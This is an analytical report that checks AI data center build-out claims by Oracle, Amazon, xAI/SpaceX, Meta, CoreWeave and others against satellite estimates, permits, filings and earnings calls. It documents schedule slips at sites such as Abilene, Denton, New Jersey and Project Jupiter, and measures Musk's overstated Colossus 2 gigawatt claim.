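Oracle's shorter-range forecast was much more accurate. On 10 June 2026, Oracle had delivered 42% of Abilene's capacity and expected to deliver another 35% within 90 days, for a total of 77%, according to the transcript in moomoo's *Oracle Q4 FY2026 earnings conference call*. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* reported that on day 92 Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk put the total at 75%, or 618 MW, which was about 16 MW short of the forecast. By June the remaining work was mostly installing chips in existing buildings, which is much easier to forecast than the construction of a new campus.

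The chip numbers fit these percentages. Crusoe designed each building for up to 50,000 chips, or 400,000 for the campus. Magouyrk said Oracle had delivered 131,000 chips at Abilene in the latest quarter, which is 33% of that total and matches the difference between 42% and 75%. He said this was 1.9 times the previous quarter's volume, which implies about 69,000 chips, or 17%, for March to May. Subtracting 17% from 42% leaves 25%, or two of the eight buildings, at the start of March. All of these figures come from Oracle, so they show that the company counted consistently but don't independently verify each other.

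### Epoch AI's mistake about Abilene

On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put Abilene at 0.6 GW of facility power, with four of the eight buildings running. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational there. Part of the gap arises because Oracle's figure is for IT power, and 200 MW of IT power is about 0.3 GW of facility power. Epoch caused the rest by counting four working buildings when there were two. It has since moved the start of Buildings 3 and 4 to 23 May, which halves its April figure.

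The mistake is understandable because, in the March image, Buildings 3 and 4 had finished shells and looked mostly like working buildings. The main visible difference was that fewer cars were parked beside them than beside Buildings 1 and 2. Epoch now takes this as a sign that the newer buildings were still ramping up.

Even the corrected date is probably a little early. Epoch chose it because it allowed one month after Oracle's post and would give Buildings 3 and 4 about the same construction time as Building 1. Oracle's figure of 42% on 10 June equals about 346 MW of IT power, or 3.4 buildings, so Buildings 3 and 4 still lacked roughly a third of their chips. Crusoe said the day before that only two buildings were operational, which seems to conflict with Oracle's figure. Both could be right if Oracle was filling Buildings 3 and 4 at the same time and Crusoe counted only finished buildings.

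The error also made the project look closer to schedule than it was. In mid-April, ten weeks before the mid-2026 deadline, Epoch's readers would have thought that half of the campus was working, when only a quarter was. The company's own number was lower and more accurate, even though outside estimates are often treated as a check on company optimism. Once a building looks finished, a specific statement from the chips' owner about what is running is usually better evidence than an image.

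### New Carlisle, and whether on-site power caused the delay

Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which runs Amazon's own chips for Anthropic, reached a gigawatt well before Abilene. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, the first seven buildings were running by June 2025 with 398 MW of IT power. Four more buildings brought the total to 626 MW in December 2025, and another five brought it to 910 MW around 23 March 2026. At Epoch's usual ratio for hyperscalers, 910 MW of IT power is about 1.09 GW of facility power. The site passed 1 GW of IT power in about October 2026.

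Cleanview's separate satellite analysis also gives March 2026 as the date New Carlisle reaches one gigawatt. The date is still uncertain because the site cools its chips with outside air and has no large external cooling units for analysts to count. Epoch based its estimate mostly on finished roofs, backup generators and the time that earlier buildings had taken. Trackers also disagree about the site's rank. The newsletter datacenterrichness noted in *Data Centers 2026* that SemiAnalysis placed it fourth, while Epoch listed it as the first to reach a gigawatt.

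Cleanview argues that on-site power slowed Stargate down, since Amazon reached a gigawatt first using grid power. OpenAI's partners chose to build their own gas plants because a grid connection can take years. Crusoe got a permit for a 360 MW plant at Abilene six days after applying, then ordered ten turbines derived from jet engines. The first two buildings opened in record time, but later ones fell behind. The Information reported that problems with power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time during its first winter.

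Some of Amazon's lead comes from an earlier start. Epoch's logs show crews clearing land at New Carlisle in February 2024 and at Abilene at the end of May. New Carlisle took about 25 months to go from land clearing to 1 GW of facility power, and Abilene about 29, if the November estimate is right. Slower building at Abilene therefore explains only about half of the gap of more than seven months between the sites' 1 GW dates.

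The images don't suggest that the gas plant caused the remaining delay either. By 24 March 2026 the plant looked complete, but Buildings 3 and 4 weren't fully operational and Building 6 had no chillers. Abilene was also never meant to run on gas alone. Crusoe's March 2025 announcement describes a 1.2 GW grid connection, with gas turbines for backup. That connection seems to have been late too. CommercialSearch's *$3.4B Joint Venture Funds AI Data Center Development* reported in 2024 that the campus, which then had 200 MW, would have 1,000 MW energized by 2025. In January 2026, Epoch described the large new substation as close to completion. The first two buildings didn't have to wait for it because a smaller substation from 2022 could already supply both, which may have contributed a lot to their record speed.

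Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is a strong counterexample. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, powered the site with gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the site went from cleared land to well over 1 GW of facility power in under 16 months, faster than either New Carlisle or Abilene. It had the advantage of an existing building, but its power supply clearly didn't make it slow.

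Cleanview's argument fits Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio much better. At the end of August 2026, Epoch AI found that twelve finished tents in the northern part of the site couldn't start running until two gas plants were ready to supply them. Drone video from 19 August showed no turbines running at the first of these plants. The second isn't due until 2028, so half of the tents may stand idle for almost two years.

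Energy has also held up Stargate's site in New Mexico, which is meant to run on natural gas fuel cells. The state's land office blocked a pipeline to the site in March 2026, according to Cleanview. In September, Wheatley (2026) reported in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* that Oracle had sent the developer a force majeure notice (a contract term for events outside a party's control) over energy delays. On-site power can therefore delay a cluster badly when the permits or fuel supply aren't secure, though at Abilene it's at most one of several causes of delay.

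### Five projections for the first gigawatt

In November 2025, Epoch AI projected the month in which each of five sites would pass 1 GW of facility power. These were Epoch's estimates rather than company promises, though it based them partly on permit filings and company statements. For Colossus 2, it cited xAI's plan to build the site in 12 months. The projections are therefore a good test of how well a careful outsider could predict a site's progress once construction was under way.

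The table converts Epoch's later estimates of IT power into facility power using Epoch's default ratios, which are 1.2 for New Carlisle and 1.4 for Colossus 2 and Abilene. For Fayetteville and Prometheus, it gives figures at both ratios because other companies built some or all of the buildings that Microsoft and Meta use there.

| Site | Projected month | IT power | Facility power | Month reached | Slip |
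|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, Anthropic) | January 2026 | 910 MW | 1,092 MW | March 2026 | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | 946 MW | 1,324 MW | June 2026 | 4 months |
| Fayetteville (Microsoft) | March 2026 | 636 MW | 763–890 MW | Not reached, and no longer projected | None to measure |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | 676 MW | 811–946 MW | Not reached; projected for January–July 2027 | 8–14 months (projected) |
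| Abilene (Oracle, OpenAI) | July 2026 | 824 MW | 1,154 MW | November 2026 (estimate) | 4 months |

None of the five sites reached a gigawatt by the end of its projected month. Three have since reached it. Measured from 4 November 2025, Abilene took about 35% longer than projected, New Carlisle 58% longer and Colossus 2 92% longer, using the end of each projected month as the projected date. Three sites are too few for a reliable average, but all three were late, and each had been under construction for at least eight months when Epoch made its projections.

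The ratio of facility power to IT power makes little difference to these results. Epoch said in November 2025 that this ratio is typically about 1.3. Using 1.3 for every site leaves the months for New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene unchanged, keeps Fayetteville below a gigawatt and puts Prometheus in April 2027.

Errors in the power estimates matter more, especially at New Carlisle. Epoch's figure for late December is equivalent to 751 MW of facility power. If the true figure was 1.4 times that, at the edge of Epoch's stated error range, the site had already passed a gigawatt and the January projection was right. The other misses are too large to explain this way. In February 2026, Epoch's log listed Colossus 2 at about 335 MW of facility power, a third of what Epoch had projected. Colossus 2 could have passed a gigawatt before June, however, because Epoch records its growth in large steps,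 such as from 490 MW of IT power on 6 April to 946 MW on 15 June. The delay was therefore between about one and four months.

The miss at Fayetteville, near Atlanta, was different because it came mostly from overestimating the site's size. Epoch had called the site a "borderline" case in November. Reaching 1 GW of total power would have required about 770 MW of IT power, assuming a total-to-IT ratio of 1.3. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* now puts the finished site at 636 MW, 17% less. There was probably some delay too, since the last two buildings started in June 2026, about three months after the projected date, and in May Epoch could still see equipment lying around one of them. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but Epoch doesn't know whether Microsoft will use them.

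Prometheus missed by the most. At the end of May it had 368 MW of IT power, or at most about 515 MW of facility power. Epoch AI's estimate for 30 November, 676 MW, assumes that two of the gas plants are now fully running. Epoch bases this assumption on documents with dates for the plants ranging from the third quarter of 2026 to "late 2026". Its latest overview of all sites already lists 676 MW as current. If the plants are late, even that figure is too high.

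### What the companies themselves had promised

Microsoft has not missed a deadline at Fayetteville, because it didn't promise a gigawatt there. It announced the site's opening on 12 November 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft brings Atlanta-based AI ‘super factory’ online* (2025), and Epoch dates the start of operations in the first two buildings to about a month earlier. The Wall Street Journal (2025) reported that Microsoft declined to say how much power the site would use, and said only that its wider network of such sites would be "multigigawatts". We can't judge whether a company is on time if it names neither a size nor a date, so a lack of missed deadlines doesn't prove punctuality.

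Amazon's best-known statements about New Carlisle described what was already running. In an October 2025 interview, the chief executive of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips were working in Indiana, which matches Epoch's estimate for the first seven buildings. But DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) described the campus as "fully operational" that month, although only seven of the 30 planned buildings were reported to be running. Those seven account for roughly 480 MW of facility power, a little over a fifth of the planned 2.2 GW.

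The same article reports that Amazon had the seven buildings running within seven months of starting construction in September 2024. According to Epoch's log, crews were clearing land in February 2024 and the buildings were operating by June 2025, 16 months later. Both figures could be accurate, since preparing a site takes months before construction of the buildings starts. But anyone who applied the seven-month figure to another company's schedule that starts with land clearing would expect its clusters far too soon.

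Meta brought Prometheus online ahead of its 2026 date, but the trade press treated Zuckerberg's separate remark about a gigawatt as a second deadline. Data Centre Magazine (2026) wrote that the site was due to draw more than 1 GW "by 2026", and measuredai, in *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, gave the target as 1 GW of working AI compute by the end of 2026.

If Meta had made that promise, it would clearly have missed it in IT power. In facility power, the higher conversion ratio would make the site only about two weeks late, a difference much too small to detect reliably from satellite estimates.

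In June 2026, Oracle reported that 115 MW of power was available at another Stargate site, in Shackelford County, Texas, more than a month ahead of schedule. Oracle didn't give the original date in that statement. Early power is a useful sign because waiting for power often delays a site, but it is much less than a working cluster. Oracle's public target for Shackelford is to begin deliveries to the customer in the first half of 2027.

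## Company guidance compared with later events

The target Oracle gave for Shackelford in June 2026 was later than the date in press reports two months earlier, when Oracle had said the site was on time. Quarterly investor calls provide a series of dated statements about the same site, which can be compared with permits, pipeline filings and satellite images to find when outsiders could first see a delay and when the company admitted it.

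### Core Scientific's delay at Denton

The neocloud CoreWeave leases many of the buildings that hold its chips. One of its landlords, Core Scientific, has a large campus in Denton, Texas. Core Scientific hands over a "powered shell", a building with electricity but no chips. CoreWeave then installs the chips and starts charging its customers, so a late handover delays its revenue.

Core Scientific's first deadline was easy to meet. When it reported its results for the third quarter of 2024, the company said it planned to "begin delivery" to CoreWeave by the end of June 2025, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, who followed the site through the company's filings. The plan covered every location CoreWeave had leased, so even a small handover at one of them would have counted. A quarter later, Core Scientific set a firmer target of delivering 250 MW by the end of 2025. It also announced a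 70 MW expansion of Denton and mentioned "several permitting challenges" that it said it had resolved with CoreWeave.

The new target may not have been a delay, since a company can begin delivering in June and still reach 250 MW in December. But in its report for the second quarter of 2025, Core Scientific cited weather and construction problems and moved its timelines to the end of the year. A satellite image from 29 October showed several buildings at Denton without chillers. SemiAnalysis told its clients to expect delays at CoreWeave.

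In CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) on 10 November, its chief executive, Michael Intrator, confirmed "temporary delays" at a "third-party data center developer". When an analyst asked whether the developer was Core Scientific, Intrator refused to discuss any single provider and said it didn't really matter which one it was.

However, Intrator's figures and the image from Denton leave little doubt that the developer he meant was Core Scientific. He said that CoreWeave had leased about 590 MW from Core Scientific, which is 20% of the 2.9 GW it had under contract, and that no provider accounted for more than about 20%. Core Scientific was therefore CoreWeave's largest landlord or close to it, which fits his description of the late capacity as "a significant block of infrastructure".

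The cut to CoreWeave's 2025 revenue forecast was a poor measure of how much capacity was late, because that capacity would have earned revenue only in the last weeks of the year. CoreWeave lowered the range from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion, a cut of just 3% at the midpoint (Fortune, 2025).

CoreWeave cut its forecast for capital spending from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion, a drop of $8.5 billion, or about 40%, at the midpoint. The company counts equipment as capital spending only once it is in service. Until then, it records the equipment as "construction in progress", which had grown by $2.8 billion in a single quarter. Most of the cut therefore reflected equipment that would enter service later than planned.

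Intrator expected to resolve the "overwhelming majority" of the delay in the first quarter of 2026. If the delayed capacity was at Denton, most of it would arrive up to three months after Core Scientific's deadline. CoreWeave's finance chief stressed that the affected customer had accepted later delivery and that the contract had kept its full value. This was reassuring for investors, but the customer still had to wait months for its chips.

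### CoreWeave's target of 1.7 GW

CoreWeave's next major target is 1.7 GW of active power, its term for power capacity already in service, by the end of 2026. It had about 590 MW at the end of September 2025 and expected more than 850 MW by December, so it would need to roughly double its active power in a year.

When Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that they had "successfully predicted" the 1.7 GW, their forecast had only matched CoreWeave's own forecast, and half the year remained.

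CoreWeave won't report its year-end figure until early 2027, but revenue gives a rough idea of its progress. Wheatley (2026), in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*, put revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $3.66 billion. A year earlier, CoreWeave earned about $1.4 billion while its active power grew from 470 to 590 MW:

- Third quarter of 2025: $1.4 billion ÷ 530 MW on average = about $2.6 million per MW
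- Third quarter of 2026: $3.66 billion ÷ $2.6 million = about 1.4 GW on average

Growing from an estimated 1.4 GW running to 1.7 GW by December looks feasible, because CoreWeave had planned to add about 260 MW in the last quarter of 2025 alone. But the 1.4 GW estimate may be too high, because newer chips probably bring in more revenue per megawatt.

In November 2026 CoreWeave also raised its revenue forecast for the year from $12.4–13.2 billion to $13–13.3 billion. This is only weak evidence that its sites are on time, because the Denton delay changed its 2025 revenue forecast only slightly.

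Intrator expected most of the 2.9 GW to enter service within "12 to 24 months" of November 2025. Because that range spans a year, individual sites could be late without making the forecast wrong.

### Nebius and DataOne in New Jersey

Nebius, another neocloud, also depended on an outside builder for its flagship 300 MW campus in New Jersey. The builder, DataOne, had no record of building data centers in the US. In March 2025, DataOne's chief executive posted targets for the first 100 MW, and Nebius later repeated them. Knuhtsen and colleagues checked the targets against satellite images of the chillers on the roof.

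| Capacity | Target set in March 2025 | Delivered | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | July 2025 | About October 2025 | About 3 months |
| 50 MW | September 2025 | January or February 2026 (estimate) | 4–5 months |
| 100 MW | End of 2025 | Not in 2025, with about 25 MW energized in mid-December | Not known |

"Delivered" here means a hall with power and cooling, so the clusters inside may have started later still.

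DataOne admitted the first delay in June 2025, when it moved the first delivery to August. In September, an executive wrote on LinkedIn that late supplies had stretched the build from four months to six, but that delivery of the full 50 MW was imminent. Images from that month show rooftop chillers being installed for only half of the building. Crews were still installing chillers for the other half on 15 December, almost three months after the post.

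The four-month figure also conflicts with the dated targets, which allowed six months for 50 MW. Under those targets, DataOne still had until the end of September, so anyone comparing the executive's post with them would have thought the building was on time.

The build was still fast. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the first 50 MW took 10 to 11 months, compared with the usual 12 to 18. DataOne used precast and prefabricated parts, and the shell went up quickly, but installing the mechanical and electrical equipment took much longer.

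The original schedule was therefore a bigger problem than the construction. An outsider who knew nothing about DataOne and assumed the project would take 12 months would have predicted March 2026, which is one or two months too late, while DataOne's own date was four or five months too early.

### Oracle in New Mexico

Oracle's guidance for its campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, contradicted what was already in the public record. The developers plan about 2.5 GW at the site, called Project Jupiter, for use by OpenAI. The campus depends on an on-site gas power plant, which needs an air permit and a pipeline.

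The original plan was for two gas plants, each designed to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for a stricter review. The applicant asked for limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons. In December 2025, the state's environment department found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and told the applicant that its filings were incomplete. The applicant also hadn't settled on the equipment, and Knuhtsen and colleagues quote its plan for 34 turbines from two manufacturers, "depending on availability for purchase". Under the public schedule, the plants would be operating by the end of 2026.

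On 20 March 2026, the State Land Office refused to let the pipeline cross state land. On 23 March, the environment department postponed its decision on the plants from April to July and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 comments. A month later, Oracle dropped the turbines and applied to use fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which would emit about 37 tons a year.

Fuel cells still need gas, so the change didn't solve the pipeline problem. In May the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which reviews interstate pipelines, opened a full review and asked Transwestern, the pipeline company, for a route that avoided state land. Transwestern replied in sworn filings that no viable alternative existed.

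Oracle took a different tone with regulators than with investors. In May it told FERC that "time is of the essence" and that delay would endanger the project's goals, according to *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026). On 10 June, Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told investors that deliveries to the customer would begin in the first half of 2027 (transcript published by moomoo). His summary of the site covered the fuel cells but not the disputed pipeline or the missing air permit. Eight days later, Knuhtsen and colleagues published a forecast that the site would first get power in 2029, at least 18 months after Oracle's date.

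Most of the news since then has made Oracle's date look less likely. The state land commissioner refused the route again on 15 July. On 14 August, one day before the pipeline was due to enter service, Transwestern gave FERC a new date of 1 February 2027. This would be early enough for Oracle, but the route still crosses the land that the commissioner has twice refused to open.

The air permit also moved slowly. The state's Supreme Court lifted a stay on it in September (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). Oracle and its partner then changed the fuel cell design to cut permitted emissions by about 35%, in response to public comments and questions from regulators, according to WebWire's *Project Jupiter Microgrid Cuts Permitted Emissions by 35%*. In mid-October, the developers had not started building the power plant because they were still waiting for the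 permit (Gentin, 2026, *Oracle touts Project Jupiter benefits during tour as wrangling over power continues*). The timetable for a decision was also in dispute, and Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) calls it unrealistic.

### What Oracle told its landlord

Oracle had meanwhile begun to protect itself against a delay. In September 2026 it sent the developer, a unit of the investment firm Blue Owl, the force majeure notice over power. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026), a Reuters report citing an unnamed source, Oracle is responsible for securing power under the contract and can't end the lease, but the notice lets it keep paying a lower, development-stage rent if the site opens late.

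On the day the news broke, Oracle told the press that "Project Jupiter remains on our planned schedule". This doesn't strictly contradict the notice, which concerned potential delays. But Oracle had asked for relief from rent in case the site was late, so it evidently took that possibility seriously, and it didn't indicate this in its public statement.

"Planned schedule" is also ambiguous. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the site was planned to come online in 2028, but Oracle had told investors in June that deliveries would begin in the first half of 2027. The two dates may refer to different milestones, such as the first handover and the opening of the whole campus. If they refer to the same milestone, the schedule slipped by at least six months without any announcement.

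Oracle has not withdrawn its date. 정 reported in October, citing the Financial Times, that Oracle had warned its partners about the power supply but was keeping its schedule. Oracle also said that its force majeure notice didn't mean it was leaving the project, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*.

SemiAnalysis could be too pessimistic in its 2029 forecast, because it assumes the site can't start without the pipeline. Oracle may bring in compressed gas by truck instead, according to a Bloomberg report described in Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026). Oracle has run a data center near Salt Lake City this way for more than a year, at about four times the cost of pipeline gas. Trucks might be enough for a small first phase, which would satisfy the guidance because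 Magouyrk said only that deliveries would begin.

But the fuel cells need an air permit no matter how the gas arrives. Developers who hadn't started building the power plant by mid-October 2026 have just over eight months to get it running by the end of June 2027. A first delivery by then looks unlikely, though one in 2028 is quite possible.

### "On schedule" in Texas

In December 2025, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had moved the completion dates of some data centers for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028. Oracle denied any delays at sites required to meet its contractual commitments. This is hard to check because the contract dates aren't public, and a site can miss an earlier public date and still meet its contract.

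Oracle and Bloomberg may also have been describing different milestones. In June 2026, Oracle still expected first deliveries in 2027 at all four of its large new sites, in Texas, New Mexico, Michigan and Wisconsin. But a site with first deliveries in 2027 could still be finished in 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) projects that three of the ten buildings at the campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will be operational in 2027 and the other seven in 2028.

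The denials in April 2026, which responded to the Financial Times estimate of late sites, were broader. Tom's Hardware quotes the replies, none of which included a date. OpenAI said that its build-out was "on schedule", and Oracle said that every data center it was developing for OpenAI was "moving forward on time". SB Energy called the site it is developing in Milam County, Texas, "one of the fastest data centers of its kind ever delivered".

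#### Shackelford County

Tom's Hardware reported that all 1.4 GW at Shackelford would be delivered in the second half of 2026. That date probably applied only to the first building, because Epoch's sources include a timeline for that building from the developer, Vantage. In early April, SynMax's images showed six cleared plots, with signs of construction on only one. Epoch's log for 14 April is more favorable, listing steel frames going up for three buildings and roofing on the first.

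Oracle's claim was still defensible based on the images alone. Even SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year, though it considered 2027 more realistic. The state building record was harder to reconcile with a 2026 date because it listed construction of the first building as finishing on 15 February 2027. Epoch allows six more months for installation and testing, so the building would be fully working in August 2027.

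In June, Oracle gave a target of the first half of 2027, two months after saying that everything was on time. Magouyrk didn't mention the 2026 date in his summary of the site. Perhaps Oracle had always worked to a 2027 schedule, and the 2026 date was for Vantage's handover of the building to Oracle. In that case, "on time" was accurate but not very informative. If both dates were for deliveries to OpenAI, the delay is between a few days and a year.

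#### Milam County

SB Energy's prediction of how fast Milam will be built can be compared with how long it took other sites to pass 1 GW. Work on the land began on 27 September 2025, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026). The table shows when Milam, planned at 1.2 GW of facility power, would have to reach 1 GW to match the pace of each of those sites.

| Site | Time from land clearing to 1 GW of facility power | Milam would need 1 GW by |
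|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Under 16 months | January 2027 |
| New Carlisle | About 25 months | October 2027 |
| Abilene | About 29 months | February 2028 |

The site will almost certainly not match Colossus 2. In late March 2026, only the first building had a steel frame, and in July Epoch still listed no computing power there. Epoch expects the full site to be complete at the end of 2028, about 39 months after clearing began. That would make it slower than all three.

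The usual pace at earlier sites suggested about January 2028, but Epoch added a year to its estimate because it considers delays more likely than early finishes. Even the earlier date would put Milam's construction speed between New Carlisle's and Abilene's, which is respectable but not exceptional. SB Energy's phrase "of its kind" could exclude Colossus 2, which started with an existing building.

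Neither Texas site is likely to have a working cluster by the end of 2026. Epoch's earliest date for any building at Shackelford is August 2027, and its only date for Milam is the end of 2028. Milam may also have a funding problem, since in October 정 listed SB Energy among the companies that had postponed or shelved plans to go public.

### How early the warnings came

In each case, outsiders had evidence of a problem before the company that would use or rent out the chips acknowledged it.

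| Site | Early public evidence | Later company statement | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denton | Core Scientific cites weather and construction problems in its report for April–June 2025 | CoreWeave reports "temporary delays" at an unnamed developer, 10 November 2025 | About 3 months |
| New Jersey | Images show chillers for 25 of 50 MW, September 2025 | DataOne calls delivery of all 50 MW imminent, the same month | No admission at the time |
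| New Mexico | State refuses the pipeline route, 20 March 2026 | Oracle says the site "remains on our planned schedule", 24 September 2026 | 6 months, with no new date |
| Shackelford | Images show one to three buildings under construction, April 2026 | Oracle gives the first half of 2027, without calling it a delay, 10 June 2026 | 2 months |

These cases are known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often companies hide delays. The accounts of Denton and New Jersey, and much of the New Mexico account, also come from SemiAnalysis, which chose examples it had predicted correctly. It found that CoreWeave's other data centers were on time.

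The builders were more open about problems than their tenants. Core Scientific reported construction problems about three months before CoreWeave did, and DataOne admitted its first delay in June 2025, three months after setting the schedule. Investors in a neocloud can therefore learn a lot from the filings of any landlords that are publicly listed.

Comparing some schedules with normal building times would have raised doubts from the start, long before any image showed a missing chiller. SynMax found that half of the projects that companies had originally promised for the last quarter of 2025 had cleared land by June 2024, at least 15 months ahead. DataOne allowed four to six months for its first 50 MW. At Shackelford, clearing began in August 2025, 11 to 17 months before a delivery due in the second half of 2026.

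The companies also forecast revenue more accurately than capacity. In June 2026, Magouyrk told investors that Oracle's deliveries in the quarter to August would be "approaching 1 GW", nearly matching the total for the previous four quarters, which was more than 1.2 GW. Oracle (2026) reported in September that it had delivered 850 MW, 15% below a gigawatt. Revenue rose by 30%, above the 27–29% that Oracle had forecast on the same call. Capacity that arrives late in a quarter adds little to that quarter's sales, so a company can beat its revenue guidance while its clusters are behind schedule.

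## Claims that a cluster was already running

When a company says a cluster is already running, outsiders can compare the claim with how the site looked that week, whereas nobody could prove Oracle's forecasts wrong on the day it made them. The best-documented claim that a cluster was already running concerns Colossus 2, the Memphis data center that xAI was building while Oracle was still fitting out Abilene.

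### Musk's gigawatt

On 17 January 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that Colossus 2 "is now operational". He called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and added, "Upgrades to 1.5GW in April". Two days later, Epoch AI replied that the site was running but probably wouldn't reach 1 GW until May. Epoch found that the site had too little cooling to run xAI's advertised 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at full power, "even in winter conditions". 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), apparently a copy of a Tom's Hardware article, includes both posts and gives the site's cooling capacity as 350 MW.

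Epoch's estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4, and an error that large would raise 350 MW only to 490 MW. For Musk's figure to be right, Epoch would have had to miss almost two-thirds of the cooling equipment.

Some of the press repeated the claim as fact. Teslarati's *Elon Musk's xAI brings 1GW Colossus 2 AI training cluster online* said the cluster already exceeded San Francisco's peak electricity demand. The article also reported xAI's claim, made around the time it raised $20 billion from investors, that Colossus 1 and 2 together now represented more than a million H100-equivalents. Epoch's current figures for that January add up to about 554,000, or 832,000 if a second cluster at Colossus 2 was already running. By Epoch's measure, the claim was too high by at least a fifth. xAI may have used a more flattering conversion, since Blackwell chips gain more over the H100 in some kinds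 of arithmetic than in others.

### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and then prepared to sell shares to the public. To do so, it had to file an S-1, which carries legal liability for false statements. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, divides Colossus 2 into much smaller parts than Musk's post did.

| Part of Colossus 2 | Processors | "Compute power" | Time to bring online |
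|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster | About 110,000 GB200 | About 210 MW | 91 days |
| Second cluster | 110,000 GB300 | 220 MW | 64 days |
| Next phase | At least 220,000 GB300 | Over 400 MW | Not yet fully operational |

More than four months after Musk's post, SpaceX listed 430 MW at Colossus 2 as online. Even with the next phase, the total was about 830 MW and 440,000 processors, short of both the gigawatt and the 550,000 chips.

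Given the power figures, the count of 110,000 must refer to single processors rather than two-processor superchips. At 210 megawatts in total, each one uses about 1.9 kilowatts, so a standard rack of 72 would use about 137 kilowatts. That is plausible for single processors but far too low for pairs.

SpaceX gave durations in that passage but no calendar dates, so the S-1 alone can't show what was running on 17 January. Epoch AI matches the first cluster to an image from 19 October 2025, in which the gas turbines looked connected, and the second to an image from 6 April 2026. By those dates, only the first cluster was running in January.

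On a more generous reading, the 64 days began as soon as the first cluster was online, so the second would have started by 22 December 2025, almost four weeks before Musk's post. This is unlikely, at least at full power, because the first large array of fans for the new cooling system still looked unfinished in an image from 13 January. But this reading gives an upper limit on what Musk could have been describing. The table converts IT power into facility power using Epoch's default ratio of 1.4.

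| What was running at Colossus 2 in January | Power | Musk's gigawatt was too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| First cluster, IT power | 239 MW | 4.2 |
| First cluster, facility power | 335 MW | 3.0 |
| Both clusters, IT power | 490 MW | 2.0 |
| Both clusters, facility power | 686 MW | 1.5 |

The best single estimate is a factor of about three, because the images fit one cluster better and a company that claims a gigawatt may well mean the whole site.

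Epoch's current figures don't independently confirm SpaceX's. Epoch's estimates of 239, 490 and 946 MW are each 1.14 times the running total in the S-1 (210, 430 and 830 MW). Epoch therefore seems to have taken the company's numbers, added an allowance for other computing equipment, and used satellite images mainly to date each step. The independent evidence is Epoch's reply in January, which relied on cooling equipment and came months before the S-1 was public. SpaceX's numbers later supported it.

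### The gigawatt in the S-1

SpaceX also wrote in the same document that Colossus 1 and 2 "collectively provide approximately 1.0 gigawatt of compute power". Musk had credited the gigawatt to just one site. Epoch estimates that Colossus 1 accounts for about 340 MW, which leaves roughly 660 MW for Colossus 2.

That is still more than the 430 MW in the first two clusters, probably because of how SpaceX counts. The company reports "Nameplate Compute Draw", the number of chips installed at the end of a quarter multiplied by the power each one needs. The measure leaves out cooling, so it is closer to IT power than to facility power. SpaceX warns that it "does not represent actual power consumption or utilization". Moss (2026) pointed out in *Musk: SpaceX Is Actively Seeking More AI Compute Customers* that some of those chips may not have been powered up.

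Comparing SpaceX's totals with Epoch's estimates for the two sites gives a rough idea of how many chips were not yet running. SpaceX's totals come from Moss for March 2025, the S-1 for March 2026 and SiliconANGLE (2026) for both Junes.

| End of | Installed, according to SpaceX | Operational at Colossus 1 and 2, according to Epoch AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 0.3 GW | 0.28 GW | 0.02 GW |
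| June 2025 | 0.4 GW | 0.28 GW | 0.12 GW |
| March 2026 | 1.0 GW | 0.83 GW | 0.17 GW |
| June 2026 | 1.4 GW | 1.29 GW | 0.11 GW |

SpaceX rounds to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt and may have some chips elsewhere, so differences this small should be treated with caution. But the gap was widest in March 2026, when crews were probably installing the next phase at Colossus 2. If so, "provide" overstated what the chips were doing. Readers who found the definition 80 pages later could correct for this, but on SpaceX's August earnings call, according to Bavto (2026), executives used the term without defining it.

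The S-1 figure also limits what Musk could have meant in January. SpaceX had about 1.0 GW installed across all its sites on 31 March. Unless it removed chips during the winter, Colossus 2 can't have had a gigawatt of chips installed ten weeks earlier, whether or not they were running.

### When the capacity arrived

Colossus 2 passed 1 GW of facility power between 6 April and 15 June, 79 to 149 days after Musk announced it. In January, Epoch forecast that this would happen in May, which is in the middle of that range.

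The June date could be slightly early. Epoch inferred from cooling for about 850 MW and generators for about 900 MW that the next phase was running, but only two weeks earlier SpaceX had said it expected to complete that phase. SpaceX reported 1.4 GW of installed chips for 30 June, which suggests that at least the hardware was in place by the end of the month.

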